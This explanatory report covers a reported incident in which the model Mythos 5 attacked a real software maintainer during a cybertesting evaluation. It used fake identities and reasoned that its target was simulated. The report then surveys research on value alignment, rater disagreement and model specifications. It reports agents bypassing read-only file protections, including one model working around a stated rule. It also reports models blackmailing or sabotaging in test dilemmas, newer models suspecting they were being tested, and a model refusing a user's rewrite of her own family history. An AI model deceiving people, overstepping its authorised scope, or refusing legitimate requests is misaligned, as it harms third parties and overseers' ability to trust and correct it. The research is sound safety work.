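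The institute and Anthropic both published assessments of the model's behaviour on October 23. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. The researchers edited a summary of the model's earlier work to add evidence that he was real, then let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

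With about four such edits, the model usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Even with 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three runs out of 25. A sincere belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore cannot fully explain its behavior. The reasons it gave for that belief were also often poor. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a person using such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

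Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos 5 runs that affected real people and organisations. The company called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had already attributed this incident and the company's own partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

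The two organisations therefore agree on the central diagnosis, but they did not reach it independently. They discussed their findings as they worked, and a few researchers on each side read the same unredacted transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which they had no clear way to verify. However, both organisations published conclusions that reflected badly on their own work (the institute's test and Anthropic's model), which counts in favour of the diagnosis.

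In the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the reason for the newer models' better behavior as a choice between improved training and awareness of being tested. The institute says it can't tell which it is.

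For its own incidents, Anthropic thinks that adding more alignment exercises to training may explain some of the improvement, because doing so reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The institute had too little information about Anthropic's training to judge that explanation. Anthropic's newer models did much worse in the company's simulation of the Mythos 5 package incident than in the institute's scenarios.

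| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation | Attempted to deliver malicious code in the institute's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 80% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | About 30% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 30% | 0.3% |

The tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so the columns are not directly comparable. Someone who saw only the institute's results might conclude that Anthropic had almost eliminated the problem, while someone who saw only Anthropic's would expect the newer models to misbehave in nearly a third of such cases. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5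 had also said its target was simulated when it attacked a real person.

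## Stated values and applied judgement, and whether AI help narrows the gap

Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project even though its developer, Anthropic, publishes a long account of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. The company also uses this document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in training. Stated values are the principles that a person, company or model professes. An applied judgement is the decision someone makes in a case that those principles should govern. A gap appears when a rater accepts a guideline and then gives a verdict that departs from it, or when a model's conduct departs from its published constitution or specification.

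Models can also describe a principle correctly and then break it. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark in which models showed knowledge of privacy norms but did not always follow them when carrying out a user's instructions.

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to email a client to explain why a report is late and say who will finish it. The assistant can read the team's calendar, which shows that Maria, the report's author, is having chemotherapy. Its two rules are to give recipients the information they need and not to share sensitive personal information. It could write that Maria is having chemotherapy, that she is on medical leave, or only that she is away and Tom will finish the report. A rater then judges the email under the same two rules.

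### Why a verdict can depart from the text

A verdict can depart from a guideline for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Careful readers disagree about whether "medical leave" is sensitive | Define the term or add examples |
| Conflicting principles | The client asks directly why Maria has missed three deadlines | Decide which principle has priority |
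| Unforeseen case | Maria has written about her illness on a public blog | Extend the rule |
| Inattention | The rater skims past the word "chemotherapy" in the last line | Read more carefully or add a check |
| A principle its authors would reject on seeing the result | A ban on mentioning health stops the assistant from telling a first-aider about Maria's seizures | Change the principle |

Only inattention is plainly an error of judgement. A rater who interprets a vague word is wrong only if no reasonable reading supports her verdict. If two principles conflict and neither has priority, any verdict departs from one of them. A rater who approves the message to the first-aider breaks the rule, but she has judged the case better than the people who wrote it.

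Suppose an auditor compares a rater's verdicts on 200 emails with the guideline and counts 30 departures. When the rater rereads those 30 emails, she finds she overlooked something in 12. On another ten, careful readers disagree about what the guideline means. Five involve a conflict or a situation the guideline doesn't cover, and in the last three, the guideline's writers change the rule after seeing the result. A checker that enforces the original text would report 30 errors when there were 12, and changing the last three verdicts to match that text would make them worse.

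One way to separate the causes in models is to add the missing rule and see whether their behaviour changes. Lim and Neo (2026) did this with coding agents in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had an AI auditor play the user to continue each one. In one scenario, the agent had to change a file that turned out to be read-only. Three models bypassed the protection in 87% to 94% of runs. An agent could reasonably have thought the lock was a fault, because nobody had told it that the lock was intentional.

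Lim and Neo then added an explicit rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the protection, so their earlier bypasses seem to have come from a missing instruction. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 runs. In one run, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then reasoned that it needed to "work around it", so a clearer rule would not have prevented that bypass.

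### Adjusting principles and verdicts to each other

The first-aider example shows why we can't always judge a verdict by a guideline. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described an alternative in the 1950s, which John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. A person compares her principles with her verdicts on particular cases. Where they clash, she revises whichever she is less willing to keep, and continues until they fit together.

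The rater might start with the rule "never mention a colleague's health". She is sure the first-aider should know about the seizures, so she changes the rule to allow disclosure when the recipient needs to know to keep someone safe, or when the colleague has agreed. She then applies the new rule to the client. He needs to know who will finish the report but not why Maria is away, so the rater withdraws her earlier approval of "medical leave".

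Two people can go through this process carefully and end up with different principles, and the result can also depend on which cases they consider first. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested the effect of order in 2012 with professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Some scenarios involved harming one person to save several, either by diverting a danger towards that person or by using the person as a means. The order of the scenarios affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

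In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the scenario. The time to reflect did not reduce the effects of order and wording, and philosophers who reported expertise on the issues were just as susceptible. The scenarios were abstract puzzles about life and death, so the results don't show how much order affects verdicts about workplace emails. But they do show that a principle someone professes after seeing a few cases can be as unstable as their verdicts on those cases.

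A second look can still help when people have made ordinary mistakes. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and language models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without new information. On multiple-choice maths, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the models' barely changed. Another task was to guess a film reviewer's rating out of ten from the review. People's average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00. All five models got worse, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rising from 1.59 to 2.06.

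The models' second guesses appeared to drift towards the ratings they gave by default, although Tao and colleagues could not rule out other explanations. The models were mostly from 2024, and each task had a correct answer, whereas the decision about Maria may not have one. If newer models behave the same way on questions of value, a model's reconsidered answer would reflect its habits more than its principles.

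### What stress tests of specifications find

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for conflicts and vague wording in a model specification. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that made the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut costs by half.

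Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and an AI judge scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct requests.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, with three AI judges deciding by majority whether each answer complied. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests. They all failed on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where their answers were most alike. If five very different answers all break the specification, there may be no answer that complies with it. For example, a user may ask for information that is useful for research but could also cause harm. Refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering may break a safety principle.

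Unanimous failure suggests such a conflict but doesn't prove it, because five models from one company can also share a fault. The measurement also depends heavily on the judges. When an objection from one of the three judges was enough to count as a failure, all five models failed on 49.4% of the requests with the most disagreement. The researchers designed the requests to provoke conflicts, so none of these percentages measures how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

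The judges also disagreed with each other. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% of answers, while o3 flagged 35.5%. The two agreed on 67.5% of answers, compared with about 51% if they had flagged answers at random at those rates. Across all three judges, kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to different readings of the specification rather than carelessness.

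One of these disagreements, like the problem of Maria's email, concerns someone else's suffering. A user asked a model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal complied with the specification, because it lets a model push back politely against requests that run counter to the user's interests. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the refusal did not comply, because the specification lets users have their own material rewritten.

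A specification can also be too coarse to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives, but the judges passed all the responses. When a specification leaves a choice open, models from the same company tend to make similar choices. Claude models, for instance, leaned towards ethical responsibility, and OpenAI's towards efficiency.

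#### When the person and the AI judge read a rule differently

Lim and Neo found a disagreement of this kind when they checked their own AI judges. In another of their scenarios, the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow, and the judge flagged any run in which the agent changed files. A person reviewed ten of these runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed with the judge on three. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the person did not count as a real change. The rubric covered editing any file, so Lim and Neo concluded that the judge was right and the person had misread the rubric.

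The judge followed the rule's text, but the person may have applied a distinction that users care about. Someone who asks why a program is slow may mind a changed comment much less than a changed program. The judge flagged 52 of 300 runs, but only about 29 would count under the person's reading if the small sample is representative. Comparing the human and AI verdicts can't settle which reading is better. Lim and Neo would have to ask users, or whoever set the rule's purpose.

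#### Different values or different readings

Tamber and colleagues measured disagreement on cases much like Maria's by collecting 3,516 judgements from 599 people about pairs of messages written by AI agents. In one scenario, the user wants to tell a human resources director, only in general terms, why a colleague is absent. The records show that the colleague has received death threats and moved to a safehouse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's message mentioned the safehouse and police protection.

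Two people agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked sensitive information, with a kappa of 0.56. They agreed almost as often, 75.8% of the time, on whether a message left out something relevant, but kappa was only 0.12. People marked just 16.5% of messages as leaving something out, so they would often have agreed by chance. They also saw only the two messages, not the records behind them, which made omissions hard to spot.

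Tamber and colleagues point out that some of this disagreement may reflect legitimate differences in values. One way to check would be to ask the same people again a month later. If they nearly always repeated their verdicts, most of the disagreement would come from stable differences between them, which a clearer rule might not remove. If they contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted each other, most of it would be noise.

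*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to simulate how people of ten nationalities would judge 500 answers about public issues. Every pair of simulated nationalities agreed on less than 90% of the answers, and some, such as the French and the Russian, agreed on less than 70%. Because these figures come from one model's predictions, they are weaker evidence of differences between countries than judgements from real people would be.

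For their own dataset, Chen and colleagues had annotators first decide whether an issue had a recognised norm or several legitimate positions. Answers had to uphold the norm where one existed, and otherwise had to include the missing viewpoints and respect local sensitivities. This avoids forcing one standard on everyone, but much of the result then depends on the initial classification. A rater who thinks medical privacy is a settled norm would reject an answer that another rater would praise for its balance.

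### Training models on reasons

Developers try to narrow the gap in models by training them on the stated values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this at Anthropic, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time.

| Further training | Harmful actions |
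|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do harm in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| A larger set of these, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

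Training on examples of correct conduct alone made little difference, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped far more. Training on advice, where a person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it, worked as well as the best of the other training sets with about 1/28 of the text. Its effect carried over to the test, where the AI itself had to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit.

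Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test could make its test results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas. Likewise, an assistant that has only seen emails with the word "chemotherapy" removed might tell the next client about a colleague's pregnancy. If it has learned that such news is the colleague's to share, it has a reason to leave out both.

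Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that could recall the constitution accurately also tended to behave better, which suggests they had done more than memorise it. But models, even Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

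These "reasons" are explanations in the model's visible answers. The experiments, which used smaller models and a limited set of tests, do not establish that the model acts because of them. The last row of the table also shows how much depends on the rewriting step, in which Claude compared each piece of advice with a section of the constitution and revised it to fit. The model was therefore trained on Claude's interpretation of the constitution. If Claude misunderstood a passage, its rewrites would have repeated the mistake throughout the training set.

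Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on documents about a specification, before the usual alignment training, can change what it later learns from examples. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. For example, one assistant might learn to protect people's privacy from the same emails about absent colleagues that teach another to protect the company from embarrassment.

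OpenAI had less success with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in closely related situations, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, documents about aligned AI gave much the same results as documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI calls these early negative results. It used different documents, models and tests from Anthropic's, any of which might explain why the results differed.

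Anthropic's researchers have also become more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many methods, selected those that carried over best, and measured them mainly on fictional dilemmas. Lindsey wrote seven months later, after Claude models had attacked real systems. Training on reasons is the more promising approach, but developers still have to test whether a model applies its stated values in each new setting.

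### AI help with applying the rule

An AI judge can help people with value judgements by applying the written rule to every case and sending disagreements to people, who correct the verdict or revise the rule. Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreements between judges to find principles that need more precise definitions, more examples or explicit rules for unusual cases.

The testing system that Tan and colleagues built for Singapore's government withholds the automatic score for a criterion if no AI judge agrees well enough with people's labels. It then calls for more human review or for changes to the criterion or the judges. Each judge applies only one criterion, because the developers found that AI judges did much worse when a single prompt covered several. When Tan and colleagues asked users about their experience of the pilot, five of the six who replied said that the system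 made evaluation more efficient. The pilot did not test whether the users' revised criteria matched their values better.

In the same system, a language model rewrites users' own criteria into more structured instructions before a judge applies them. The rewriting can remove vagueness, but it can also change the meaning. If a manager writes "don't overshare about colleagues" and the model turns this into "do not disclose medical conditions", the judge will apply the new rule consistently and miss an email about a colleague's divorce.

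The choice of which disagreements to review can also change the results. Chen and colleagues asked five AI models to recheck only the answers that people had labelled appropriate, and sent an answer back if at least four models objected. This can catch problems that people missed, but it leaves answers labelled "inappropriate" unchecked.

Suppose people judge 1,000 emails, wrongly approving 25 and wrongly rejecting 25. If a one-way review corrects 20 of the wrong approvals, total errors fall from 50 to 30, but 25 of the remaining 30 are wrong rejections. An assistant trained on these labels would learn to say less about colleagues than the people intended.

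People's reasons can also help AI judges. Tamber and colleagues gave four AI judges the comments people had written about two earlier messages in the same scenario. The judges then agreed more with each other about whether a new message leaked information, with average kappa rising from 0.47 to 0.71. On a small set that the researchers had labelled themselves, giving the judges comments about one message raised their kappa with the researchers on the other message from 0.45 to 0.54. The human raters' majority vote scored 0.62.

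A judge without such guidance can make strange judgements. Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 recreate the labels for another privacy benchmark, about what people need to disclose in various situations. For a performance review, GPT-5.5 labelled it necessary to disclose that the employee had not missed a day since becoming sober. A reviewer who only confirmed that this fact was relevant to attendance might not consider whether the employee would want her manager to know about her addiction.

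Even a sound rule can have drawbacks when a model applies it. In one test, Tamber and colleagues told agents to consider the relationship between sender and recipient before disclosing anything. Claude Opus 4.7 then leaked information in 22.8% of scenarios, down from 34.1%, but left out relevant information in 16.5%, up from 10.8%. GPT-5.5 improved on both, with leaks falling from 23.3% to 14.5% and omissions from 18.3% to 17.5%. Some of the apparent conflict between privacy and helpfulness therefore comes from how well the model applies the principles rather than from the principles themselves. The researchers had selected scenarios in which models leak, so the rates would be lower for ordinary emails.

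### An analysis after the first verdict

AI help can also come after the rater has reached her own verdict. Tamber and colleagues' raters first had to mark any leaks and omissions, choose the better message and explain why. They then saw an AI-written comparison of the information in the two messages, and could change any of their answers before saving. The researchers told the AI not to judge privacy or relevance. In Maria's case, it might note that one email mentions medical leave and the other does not.

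This order protects the first verdict from the AI's influence, and leaving out the AI's own verdict should reduce over-reliance, as it did in fact-checking. But a list can steer people too, because someone has to choose what goes on it. In a screenshot of the rating page, the AI's comparison points out that one message copies in a school nurse. The rater's saved notes on the same page include the objection that the user had not asked for this. The screenshot doesn't show whether the rater noticed the nurse before or after the AI mentioned her.

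Researchers could answer that question from the full dataset if it includes both versions of each verdict. The paper does not report how many people changed their verdicts after seeing the comparison, or in which direction. The paper therefore shows that the procedure is practical at large scale, but not that it brought people closer to their own values.

In Tao and colleagues' study, people's guesses about film ratings mostly became more accurate when models revised them. But the models were more accurate than the people to begin with, so pulling any guess towards a model's usual answer would tend to help. When models revised each other's guesses, the results almost always got worse. A question of value has no reviewer's rating to check answers against, so a shift towards the model's usual answer could look just like an improvement.

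### Mediated and simulated deliberation

An AI system can also help a group work out a shared position. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), with 5,734 participants in the UK. In small groups, each member wrote an opinion on a social or political question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose a statement, then revised it after the members criticised it.

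Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. They often changed their views afterwards, and the groups became less divided. The best statements kept the majority's position while including the minority's objections. Raters who disagreed about "medical leave" might use such a system to draft a rule: say who will take over, and give a reason for the absence only if the colleague has agreed.

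Members who can criticise a draft can say when the AI has misunderstood them, which a rater who sees only a verdict can't do. But agreement within a group does not show that its members have come closer to their considered views. The system chooses statements it predicts people will endorse, and people may endorse a well-written compromise without noticing what it leaves out. The group also may not include Maria, who has the most at stake.

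In a 2023 essay, *A proposal for importing society's values*, Jan Leike suggested having small, representative groups deliberate about questions of value and training a language model on the records. The model could then simulate deliberations about new questions. Real groups can't meet about every email an assistant writes, so simulations would make careful deliberation available in far more cases.

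Developers could test such a simulation by holding some recorded deliberations out of training and comparing the model's conclusions with the real ones. That would show how well it predicts groups on similar questions. On unfamiliar questions, where people need it most, the only direct check would be to convene a real group. The danger is that a model can produce plausible opinions for people it has never consulted, as when Gemini simulated ten nationalities for Chen and colleagues. If participants had AI help during the recorded deliberations, the simulation would also learn whatever influence that help had.

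### A study that could tell whose view prevailed

To find out whether AI help moves people towards their own considered views or towards the model's, researchers could randomly assign raters to assistants with different leanings. Suppose one assistant is strict about privacy and would approve 20% of a set of emails about absent colleagues, while a more permissive one would approve 80%. Raters first accept or edit a guideline, judge each email alone, and then revise their verdicts with help from one of the assistants. The assistants' influence on the final verdicts is

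w = (a₂ − a₁) / (m₂ − m₁)

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares of emails the two assistants would approve, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares their raters approve after getting help. If w is 0, it makes no difference which assistant a rater had. If w is 1, the raters' approval rates differ as much as the assistants' do. If raters with the strict assistant approve 41% of the emails and the others approve 59%, w is 18/60, or 0.3.

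With 200 raters per assistant, each judging 20 emails, the study could reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points between the groups. This assumes that a tenth of the variation in verdicts comes from differences between raters. Other raters would get either a neutral list of facts or only extra time, to separate the effect of the assistant's opinion from the effect of a second look.

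A low w would not be enough, because two assistants can share a blind spot and push everyone the same way. The researchers would also need an estimate of people's considered views that AI has not influenced. To get one, they could ask another group to judge the emails over several weeks without AI. This group would read arguments that people had written for both sides, hear from employees whose colleagues had disclosed their illnesses, and be free to change the guideline. Half of the group would see the emails in reverse order. If that alone changed the approval rate by ten points, the researchers could not treat a five-point difference between aided and unaided raters as meaningful.

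A month later, the raters who had used an assistant would judge some of the same emails and some new ones without AI. If the help had clarified their own values, their verdicts should have moved closer to those of the group that had worked without AI, whichever assistant they had used. The researchers would also have to record every change to the guideline. A strict assistant might persuade a rater to adopt a strict rule, which she would then follow consistently. That would close the gap between her stated values and her verdicts, but only because she had taken on the assistant's values.
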